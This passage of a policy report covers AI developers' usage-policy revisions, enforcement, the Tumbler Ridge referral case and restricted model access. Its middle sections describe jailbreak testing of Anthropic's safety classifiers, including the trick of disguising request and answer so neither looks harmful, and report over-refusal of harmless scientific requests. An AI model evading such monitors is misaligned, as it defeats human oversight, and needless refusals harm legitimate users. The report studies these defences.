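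The new wording more accurately reflects what a developer usually knows. A classifier gives grounds for suspicion, and even an investigator who reads the conversations may be unable to tell whether a user is writing phishing emails to train staff or to steal passwords. If Anthropic had to be certain before acting, it would have to leave many dangerous accounts alone or claim more certainty than it had.

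However, Anthropic can now also terminate an account on suspicion alone. Since most flags for rare violations are false, this power could harm many innocent customers. A better rule would allow a warning or a temporary limit on suspicion, but would require a finding that the user had broken a rule before termination, except where waiting could lead to serious harm. Anthropic may follow something like this in practice, but its policy doesn't commit it to doing so.

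### How much notice users get

Anthropic and OpenAI usually announce a revision about a month before it takes effect:

| Revision | Announced | In force | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 10 May | 6 June | 27 days |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 15 August | 15 September | 31 days |
| OpenAI, 2025 | By 3 October | 29 October | At least 26 days |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 8 October | 12 November | 35 days |
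| OpenAI, 2026 | 21 October | 20 November | 30 days |

The announcement date for OpenAI's 2025 revision comes from a copy of the policy printed on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's changelog lists that revision under the day it took effect, but lists the 2026 revision under the day it was announced. A reader who assumed both dates marked the same event would misjudge how much warning customers had.

The old rules still apply during the notice period, as OpenAI told customers in *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026). This does little harm when the revision clarifies an existing ban. For example, people running fake news sites on Claude gained nothing from Anthropic's 35-day notice period, because the old policy already prohibited this. When a ban is entirely new, notice gives people time to finish the harmful work. Anthropic therefore gave no notice period when it banned new ways to break encryption,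 three days after disclosing the weaknesses that prompted the ban.

The length of notice should also depend on how much work it takes to comply. A company can add an AI disclosure to its chatbot in an afternoon, but Anthropic's new conditions for physical equipment are harder to meet. A factory that lets Claude control a robot arm without human approval may need to install an independent speed limiter and arrange for a qualified person to watch the arm. Thirty-five days is a short time to buy, fit and test such equipment, although the factory could have a person approve each command in the meantime.

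Anthropic offers to email customers when its usage policy changes, and OpenAI has a form for people who want updates. But the end users of a deployer's product will probably hear about a change only if the deployer tells them.

### Political uses from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's ban on political campaigning and lobbying at first applied to businesses. In May 2024, the company said it had "consistently prohibited" these activities and was now defining them more clearly, but it also merged its rules for businesses and individuals, which extended the ban to everyone. The new definitions were broad, and from June 2024 users could not promote or advocate for a particular political "candidate, party, issue or position". Bus routes are often political issues, so a resident who asked Claude to help argue for a new one could have broken this rule.

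The rule seems to have affected political campaigners more than people spreading lies. In the weeks before the 2024 US election, less than 1% of conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections. Anthropic found that a small proportion of these broke its policy, mostly through political campaigning. It didn't say how much of the campaigning was deceptive, so the finding doesn't show how many harmless uses the rule prohibited.

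In August 2025, Anthropic explained that it had adopted the broad ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. Users had since complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The company replaced it with bans on deception, disrupting elections and targeting voters, and began to allow honest campaigning.

Anthropic went further in the 2026 version and, Rijo reports, removed a clause against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The remaining rules on democratic processes cover automated calls that hide their artificial origin, false statements about candidates or voting, impersonation, disruption and voter suppression.

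News outlets described the change in opposite ways. Rijo emphasised the end of the targeting ban, while Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, reported that the company was tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms. Both were partly right, because Anthropic relaxed the rule on targeting and spelled out more kinds of deception. But the new version took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterms, so the targeting ban remained in force throughout the campaign.

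The 2025 change looks like a sensible correction, because Anthropic identified legitimate uses that the old rule had blocked and kept the parts that dealt with deception. The case for dropping the targeting ban is weaker. The company said that year that it wanted to prohibit political activity that was "misleading or invasive", and targeting can be invasive even when the message is true. For example, a campaign could use Claude to write to each voter about the illness or debt that its data suggests they have. A candidate might also send different messages to different voters, which opponents and journalists would struggle to check.

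Campaigns can reasonably reply that they have long sent farmers and nurses different leaflets, and that a small campaign may be unable to afford this without AI. Anthropic's other rules, such as those on misusing health data and on monitoring people's online activities without consent, also still prohibit some invasive targeting. A narrower ban on political targeting with sensitive personal data would have addressed the privacy objection and still let a candidate write separately to farmers. OpenAI has kept its complete ban on campaigning and lobbying, which avoids these distinctions but also excludes honest campaigners.

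Narrowing a rule makes later violation rates hard to compare with earlier ones. After it began allowing honest campaigning, Anthropic estimated that 0.002% of conversations in September 2026 violated its election rules. Much of what counted as a violation in 2024 would no longer have counted, so a fall in the rate wouldn't show that users were behaving better.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses, which it had listed beside weapons development among activities with a high risk of physical harm. It continued to forbid using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI says only that it updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", so customers who relied on the changelog would not have learned that the military ban was gone. The Intercept reported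 the removal two days later.

OpenAI told The Intercept that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said some national security uses fit its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it said the old wording had not made clear whether such work was allowed.

Critics thought OpenAI had given up more than it admitted. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, said the old policy had clearly ruled out military use, while the new one put more emphasis on flexibility and legality. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, suggested that the company could now support military operations as long as its work did not directly involve weapons. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry,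 questioned the timing, given reports that Israel was using AI to select targets in Gaza.

OpenAI was right that the old rule was too broad. Read literally, it could have stopped an army doctor from summarising medical research. But Suchman's objection is also strong. An army needs intelligence analysis, translation and supply planning to fight a war, and a ban on weapons doesn't clearly cover any of them. OpenAI could have solved the problem it described by adding an exception for defensive security and medical work. Instead, it deleted the whole phrase, which also removed the explicit barrier to military planning. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American defence company, to improve defences against drones.

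OpenAI's current rules are more detailed. They prohibit developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones, and require OpenAI's approval for any national security or intelligence purpose. Even approved customers must preserve human judgement in high-stakes decisions such as the use of force, and may not use OpenAI's tools for mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI's agreements with these customers are mostly private, so it is difficult to know how much military use it has approved.

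### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google's case differs because the text it withdrew was a commitment about its own work, not a usage policy. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles. They included a list of applications the company would not pursue, such as weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

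Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, senior vice-president James Manyika and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

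Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned its red lines and said the decision showed why voluntary principles could not replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

The rules for Google's customers did not change. Its prohibited use policy still bans tracking people without their consent and has no weapons clause. But in February 2025, Google dropped the pledge not to build weapons from its principles. A general promise to respect international law is much weaker than that pledge, because many weapons are lawful.

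### Telling a correction from a retreat

A company can make money by correcting a bad rule or by retreating from a good one, so a commercial motive doesn't show which it has done. An overbroad rule turns away legitimate customers, so correcting it will usually bring in money. Anthropic presumably gained some business when it allowed honest campaigning, but that isn't evidence that the old ban was a good rule.

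When a company relaxes a rule, it is useful to ask whether a smaller change would have solved the problem it described. In 2025, Anthropic said its political ban was blocking research and civic education, and it kept its rules against deception. OpenAI said its military ban left defensive security work in doubt, but it also lifted the ban on uses unrelated to that problem, so only part of its change corrected the problem it had described.

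Google's stated reason for withdrawing its 2018 pledges was that the world had become more competitive and dangerous. It did not mainly argue that the pledges had blocked harmless work. That would have been hard to argue, because when Google adopted them it said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, search and rescue, and healthcare for veterans. The reason it gave may be a good one for a democracy's companies to build weapons. But it is a reason for giving up the old commitment, so the change was a retreat, whether the pressure behind it was commercial, political or both.

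Timing is also evidence of why a company withdrew a rule, though weaker evidence. If a company removes a rule shortly before signing a contract in the same field, there is reason to suspect it did so for the contract, but it may have noticed that the rule was badly written only when a customer asked about it. OpenAI's work with DARPA fits either explanation.

Finally, a company that is correcting a mistake has little reason to hide it. Anthropic publicly explained the 2025 change to its political rules, and Google announced its new principles in a blog post, while OpenAI's changelog left out the most controversial part of its revision. Yet an unannounced deletion isn't always a sign of bad faith. In 2023, Anthropic told users not to "gamble or bet on sports" with its products. The ban was missing from the June 2024 policy, and the announcement of that policy didn't mention the removal. Perhaps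 nobody thought it important enough to explain. Outsiders can still discover the change because Anthropic keeps its old policies online, but they have to compare the versions themselves. Developers could save them the trouble by listing the deleted rules with each revision and giving a reason for each deletion.

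## Blocking requests and sanctioning accounts

When someone attempts a prohibited use, the model may refuse the request or a real-time safeguard may block it. Staff may later review the account, and the developer may then sanction the user. Staff who review an account have much more information than the model had when it refused, so a refusal alone is poor evidence against the user.

Someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium in large quantities might be a vaccine researcher, a novelist or a terrorist, and all three could use the same words.

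### From refusal to review

The model's first response depends on its training. Klyman notes that OpenAI removed some prohibited material from GPT-4's training data and then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. But developers rarely want a model to refuse a whole subject. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse to provide instructions or planning that could enable violence, but to answer neutral questions about violence without giving operational detail. A chatbot trained in a similar way might explain why vaccine makers grow dangerous bacteria but leave out the method.

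A model can use everything in the conversation, but it can't check whether any of it is true. A user who says they work in a vaccine laboratory may be lying. The model may also refuse harmless requests by mistake, and Anthropic tests its models for this. Determined users can often get past a refusal. Klyman cites research showing that customers who trained a model further through the developer's API could remove much of its tendency to refuse.

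Developers sometimes decide that a user's reason for a request shouldn't matter. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, even if the details are available elsewhere online. This makes ChatGPT less useful to historians, but OpenAI no longer has to determine whether a user is one.

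If the model starts to answer the question about bacteria, a real-time safeguard can still stop it. The safeguard is usually a separate classifier, so a user who gets the model to answer may not get past the classifier. The classifier checks text for dangerous content, usually without information about who is asking, so it would block the vaccine researcher as well as the terrorist. A blocked request therefore doesn't prove a violation, because a usage policy prohibits conduct, such as developing a weapon, and the same text can serve both permitted and prohibited conduct.

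Later review can consider more context. OpenAI searches for violations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. When these systems flag an account, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. They might see that a user who asked about bacteria has spent a month on a vaccine protocol, or has also asked about the ventilation of a railway station. They may then find a violation, ask for a more detailed review or dismiss the flag. Since most flags for rare violations are false, this human review protects many innocent users.

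Some of these layers don't apply to every user. When a request comes through another company's product, the developer may see only that company's account. Klyman points out that a cloud platform would need separate systems to enforce each developer's policy, and he found little evidence that platforms had built them. With open weights, the trained refusal is the only layer that comes with the model, and users can remove it with further training.

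### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on real-time safeguards. Its constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written description of permitted and prohibited content. Researchers use a model to generate many artificial examples from this description and train the classifiers on them. The published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

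In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). At that rate, there would be about 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million conversations.

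In further tests, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past this design by disguising a request or an answer so that neither looked harmful by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes their solution, an exchange classifier that checks the answer together with the question that produced it. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair.

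The researchers then cut the cost by using a cheap check to decide which exchanges needed an expensive one. Their final system works in four steps:

1. While Claude writes an answer, a linear probe monitors its activations, the numbers the model computes in order to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange seems.
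2. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so that one alarming word doesn't trigger a block.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which the researchers trained from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system calculates a final score, 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the second classifier's score, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

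The probe takes almost no extra compute because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. It is also useful in the final score because it tends to make different mistakes from the second classifier.

Training the probe was difficult because it has to classify an answer before the answer is complete. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, but the training data has only one label for each exchange. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident that the content was harmful. If they had weighted every token equally, the probe would have learned to flag harmless openings.

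### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic tested each version by offering rewards to people who could find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
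|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found only one vulnerability in the final system, but this could be partly luck, since they would have found only about four at the first design's rate. The evidence for reading questions and answers together is stronger. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in the three newer systems combined, when they would have found about 19 at the first design's rate. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers changed the rewards and some of the questions between rounds.

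In about 1,700 hours of testing, no one found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. This is encouraging but doesn't mean that no such method exists. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find one that worked against the version with two classifiers in sequence, though it took considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. The attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, although the researchers say their method may underestimate the rate. A fixed set of old attacks is also an easier test than facing people who keep inventing new ones.

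Even when an attack succeeds, it may make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% with one method of disguise and 32.3% with another. The large gap between the two suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

The final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than the first design's. The 2026 paper reports that the final system refused 0.05% of traffic, while the first design refused 0.073% when the researchers ran it again. The 2025 paper's figure of 0.38% came from a different test, so comparing it with the 0.05% overstates the reduction. The final system's rate is slightly higher than those of the two intermediate systems.

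The 0.05% also includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate. Of 10 million exchanges, the probe would send about 550,000 to the second classifier, and the system would block about 5,000. Few people are trying to build such weapons, so most of the 5,000 would probably be harmless. Many would come from scientists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

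The saving in computing power is much clearer. The final system needs 3.5% as much as the first design. If the first design still added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%. Expense is therefore a weak reason for a developer not to filter its most dangerous subjects.

These results don't show that similar filters would work for phishing or harassment, where the harm depends more on the user's purpose than on the text.

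### Choosing a sanction

When a developer suspects a violation, it can choose from a range of sanctions. Anthropic doesn't specify in its policy which violations lead to which sanction, but the effects of each one suggest when it fits:

| Response | Effect | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a conversation | The user has to start again | Trouble confined to one chat |
| Warning | The user learns about the rule | A first, minor breach that may be a misunderstanding |
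| Throttling | The user can make fewer requests | Suspected automated abuse |
| Limiting access | The user loses a feature or subject | Misuse of one tool by an otherwise ordinary customer |
| Suspension | The user loses all access for a time | Serious suspicion that staff still need to check |
| Termination | The user loses access permanently | A confirmed violation that is serious or repeated |

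Ending a conversation is the mildest response because the user keeps the account. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) quotes a staff member as saying that ending conversations will remain the main response to people who abuse Claude. OpenAI is giving ChatGPT a similar ability for chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and Constantin reports that the company may pause an account after several such endings. Waiting for several seems sensible, since a user might have one such chat on a bad evening or while writing a short story, but these explanations become less likely when the chats recur.

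Google also responds more severely to repeated violations. It notifies the user when it confirms a violation, and after repeated violations it may restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account. A user who loses the whole account could lose their email, photographs and documents, so restricting only the AI products would fit most violations better.

A gradual approach would be wrong for some violations. OpenAI bans accounts that try to involve ChatGPT in sexual fiction about children, and Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. A warning can also help a deliberate wrongdoer by revealing what the developer has noticed. Banning a coordinated network's accounts one at a time would give the operators time to adapt, so it makes sense to ban them together, as OpenAI did with the network behind the International Burke Institute.

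Sanctioning a deployer's account requires more care because many innocent people may depend on it. If one pupil uses a tutoring app to plan an attack, terminating the app's access would also cut off every other pupil. The developer would usually do better to tell the deployer and give it a short deadline to remove that user. Termination makes more sense if the deployer ignores the warning or built the app for a prohibited purpose.

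A developer of open-weight models has no account to sanction and may have to go to court to enforce its licence. Klyman doubts this would work, because such licences depend on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights.

### How banned users return

A banned user can open a new account, use another existing one or borrow someone else's. Anthropic prohibits all three, and also prohibits customers from giving access to a person it has banned. But someone who has already ignored one rule may well ignore these too, so the developer has to detect banned users who return.

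OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Developers can look for shared payment details, devices or patterns of behaviour, but these can mislead. Two siblings may share a computer, and a school may share an internet connection. A developer that acts on weak matches will ban innocent people, but requiring a strong match will miss anyone who changes a few details. Identity checks would make it harder for banned users to return, but millions of law-abiding users would also have to prove who they are.

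A ban can also make a dangerous person harder to monitor, because the developer can no longer see what they write once they move to another company's chatbot or an open-weight model. This isn't a good reason to keep helping them, but they may still be dangerous after the ban.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

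Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. The company banned the account for violating its usage policy but found no "credible and imminent planning", O'Leary (2026) wrote. At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, 1News (2026) reported.

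According to the Canadian website Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI also said it didn't refer people to the police more readily because it wanted to avoid excessive enforcement. An unexpected police visit, it said, can be distressing. That concern is reasonable. Many people write violent stories or describe violent thoughts they will never act on, and some would stop seeking help if they expected a chatbot to report them. Armed officers can also make a mental health crisis worse.

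The staff may have disagreed with the decision. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by a law firm critical of OpenAI, describes press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit it filed in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the allegation.

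Outsiders cannot properly judge OpenAI's decision not to call the police because the company has not released the conversations. The province asked for them, and its attorney general said OpenAI refused. The decision may have been reasonable at the time if the conversations contained only vague violent fantasies, but it would be much harder to defend if they named a school or a weapon.

In either case, the requirement that a threat be "imminent" suits an emergency call but works badly for a person who becomes more dangerous over several months. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even someone certain it would happen might not have called it imminent in June. The police might also have been able to combine a report with information that OpenAI lacked, such as earlier visits to the home or access to guns. But a developer that reported everyone who might become dangerous within a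 year would send the police reports about a huge number of harmless people.

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who returned after a ban for violent activities, but O'Leary wrote that it found this account only after the police had published the suspect's name. The company then gave the account to the police. A referral in June might not have prevented the attack, but the ban was the only measure OpenAI took.

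OpenAI's conduct just after the shooting also drew criticism. Provincial officials said the company didn't mention the account at a prearranged meeting with them the next day. Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI asked the province for a police contact the day after that meeting.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now uses more flexible criteria for referring users to the police. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help staff assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag violence.

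Some of these changes apparently came before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago". She didn't say whether staff had applied the new criteria to earlier bans. They could have done so with modest effort, because they had already identified the accounts. When a developer lowers its threshold for referral, it should review the cases that fell just short of the old one.

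The Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC) objected that OpenAI had not explained how it would meet its commitments, and argued that Canada needed enforceable legal duties. A legal duty would at least stop a company from quietly raising its reporting threshold again. It would have to be narrow, though, because a company that faces penalties only for failing to report will tend to report too much.

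The lawsuits may settle some of these questions. In September 2026, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new cases against OpenAI, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for leaving mediation. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss dozens of earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are. The province replies that OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

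OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. That is a little over two a day for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so referrals remain rare. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Without an earlier figure, it is unclear how much referrals have increased since the shooting, if at all.

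OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he must have been detained by about 20 June, before the quarter in question began. His case therefore isn't evidence about those 200, though it may still be a good example of a referral.

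The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, OpenAI should change the practice, because investigators need both sides of a conversation to interpret a violent message. The chatbot may have just suggested a crime story, or it may have encouraged a confused person.

A developer can also alert someone close to the user instead of calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In April, it announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact, whom OpenAI would notify when the user may need support. A relative may know whether the person is writing a novel or has just bought a gun. But some relatives are abusive, and others are the intended victims, so alerting them can't replace referral to the police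 in the most serious cases.

### Notice and appeals

A user who doesn't know why they lost access can't correct a mistake or change their behaviour. Klyman reports that of ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined in 2023, only two gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. Google now sends a notice with an appeal link, in the product or by email, when it restricts an account. OpenAI also accepts appeals.

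A useful notice to a sanctioned user would name the rule and the approximate date of the violation. A chemistry teacher can answer a notice that says "You broke our policy on weapons on 3 May" more easily than one that says "you violated our terms". The developer would sometimes have to withhold details to protect an investigation, but that is a poor reason to send a vague notice to someone it flagged over one conversation.

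Appeals provide limited evidence of how often bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, the number of bans Anthropic overturned equalled about 3% of the appeals it received. The share of all its bans that were wrong could be higher or lower, because a spammer with hundreds of accounts may appeal every ban automatically, while an innocent user may switch to another chatbot without appealing.

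A developer could estimate how often it bans accounts by mistake. It could draw 1,000 banned accounts at random, mix them with accounts it had investigated and cleared, and give them all to reviewers who don't know the original decisions. If the reviewers would have cleared 50 of the banned accounts, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. The reviewers could also make mistakes, but the sample would include users who never appealed.

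Appeals are also a slow remedy for a blocked request. The vaccine researcher may need an answer today. If a reviewer agrees next week that the block was wrong, the decision will help only future users.

### Researchers who look for flaws

Good-faith researchers are especially likely to trigger these safeguards because they often have to break a rule to test it. To find out whether a chatbot will help a stalker, a researcher has to ask it the questions a stalker would ask. A classifier can't distinguish the researcher's requests from a stalker's, and a reviewer may have only the researcher's own explanation of their purpose.

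Klyman describes a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, who found that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from their usage policies. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise that developers won't punish people for testing their systems in good faith. Without that promise, researchers risk losing accounts they need for other work, and may avoid the subjects most likely to embarrass the company.

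The campaign has not won a general exemption from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose policies still prohibit such tests without permission. Developers do invite some outsiders to test their systems. Anthropic recruited testers for its classifiers through the security company HackerOne, and government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of the system. These tests produced valuable results, but Anthropic decided what to test. A sociologist who wanted to know whether Claude gives worse legal advice to immigrants might not fit any programme, and would need permission if the test involved bypassing a safeguard.

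Developers can fairly object to a complete exemption, since any attacker could claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour with conditions could meet much of this objection. Researchers would register an account, describe the harm they were studying, stop once they had shown a flaw and report it privately before publishing. In return, the developer would promise not to ban them without human review. It could still require advance permission for tests that might produce working instructions for a weapon, since a successful test would itself be dangerous.

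### The figures an outsider would need

Developers now explain more about how they enforce their rules. In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford's 2023 comparison of ten leading developers, only three disclosed how they enforced their usage policies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now publish at least an outline of how they detect violations and what sanctions may follow. However, three large companies aren't a fair sample of the industry, and they have published more about their procedures than about the results of enforcement.

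OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It will cover violence and other safety issues and include "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing particular figures, such as the number of bans.

A total number of bans would not be enough anyway. If bans fell by half, misuse might have fallen, the detection system might have got worse, or users might have moved elsewhere. An outsider who wanted to judge a developer's enforcement should ask for:

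- the number of accounts that received each sanction, by rule, along with the number of active accounts
- the share of attacks that got past the safeguards in tests by outsiders, and how long the testers tried
- the share of blocked requests that were permitted uses, with separate figures for groups such as biologists and security researchers
- the error rate in a random sample of bans, as well as the number of appeals, the share that succeeded and the usual waiting time
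- the number of banned users whom the developer caught returning, and how long they had been back
- the number of police referrals by country, and how many the police found to be groundless

For the most serious cases, the outsider should also ask how often managers overruled reviewers who recommended a referral. That figure would not identify any user, and after Tumbler Ridge it is hard to see a good reason for keeping it secret.

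## Controlling who gets access

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester working for a hospital may ask a model to turn a known flaw in the hospital's login page into working attack code. A criminal who plans to extort the hospital would ask for the same code. Only the tester has the hospital's permission, which isn't part of the request and which a criminal can falsely claim to have.

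A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish someone testing a hospital's security from a criminal planning an attack. If the model is good at writing attack code, refusing everyone leaves the hospital less well tested, and answering everyone helps the criminals. For some dual-use work, developers therefore base access on who the user is. They vet people in advance, when there is time to check a passport, company registration or record of past work, and relax the filters for those who pass.

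### Approving every application

The strictest control is to require approval for every product before it launches. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021. Deployers had to describe their applications and wait for a decision.

The changelog in OpenAI's usage policy shows how the company's review of applications changed. In March 2021 OpenAI added detailed requirements for particular cases. A year later it reorganised the policy around "App Review", and in June 2022 it sorted applications into categories with requirements for each. The categories probably saved work, since a reviewer with a standard list of requirements for copywriting tools doesn't have to consider each new one from scratch. OpenAI stopped requiring advance approval in October 2022 and registration two weeks later.

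This control burdened every deployer, including the great majority with harmless products. A start-up could not earn anything from a finished product until OpenAI approved it, and risked a refusal after months of work.

OpenAI gives no reason in the changelog for ending the review, but scale is a likely one. In March 2021 it counted more than 300 applications built on GPT-3, few enough for a small team to review. That November it removed the waiting list for new customers, and the number of proposals must have grown quickly. The review also happened too early to catch much of the misuse, before a product had any users. Monitoring could detect some of the worst uses of GPT-3, such as racist role-play, which depended on what people typed into it later.

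Once OpenAI dropped registration, however, it no longer had customers' own descriptions of what their products were for, so it had less to compare their traffic with.

### Microsoft's limits on facial recognition

A developer can restrict a single capability and leave the rest of its service open. In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before using its cloud service to recognise faces, and gave existing customers a year to apply. Microsoft approves particular purposes, such as verifying someone's identity, and does not let American police departments use the service for facial recognition. Anyone can still use face detection, which finds a face in a picture without identifying the person.

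Microsoft also withdrew features that inferred a person's emotions, age or gender. It made an exception for its own app Seeing AI, which describes their surroundings to people who are blind or have low vision. The features had a good use, but Microsoft evidently didn't want to judge which customers would use them only that way.

This burdens customers much less than reviewing every application would, because a company that wants to translate documents or transcribe meetings never has to apply. But Microsoft offers facial recognition only to customers and partners that its account staff manage. A two-person company that wants to sort family photographs by who is in them may have no account manager, and so no way to apply.

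### Releasing the strongest models to selected users

Anthropic restricted access to an entire model when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It let selected organisations use the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The next version, Mythos 5, also went to a small group of vetted partners.

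Anthropic has released a model to everyone without giving everyone access to all of its abilities. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser filters for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Fable users can ask it to find vulnerabilities in software but not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. When they ask for an exploit, a penetration test or a search for flaws in a compiled program, Anthropic passes the request to one of its less capable Opus models. This is better for legitimate users than a refusal, because they still get some help. But a tester who relies on Opus may miss, without knowing it, a flaw that Mythos would have found.

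Selection also favours organisations that are already well known. A small company that writes software for dental clinics may have as many software flaws as a bank and far fewer people to fix them, but AI developers are less likely to see it as an important partner. At first, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of organisations in the United States. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Anthropic still decides which ones to admit.

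Within weeks, restricted release also failed to keep some outsiders from using Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group gained access in April, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

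Vetting the partner organisations could not have prevented this intrusion, because the intruders never applied for access. A developer that restricts a model also has to control the staff and suppliers who can reach it, and watch for use by anyone other than approved customers. The group apparently used the model undetected for weeks, which is more worrying than the original lapse.

### What an identity check can do

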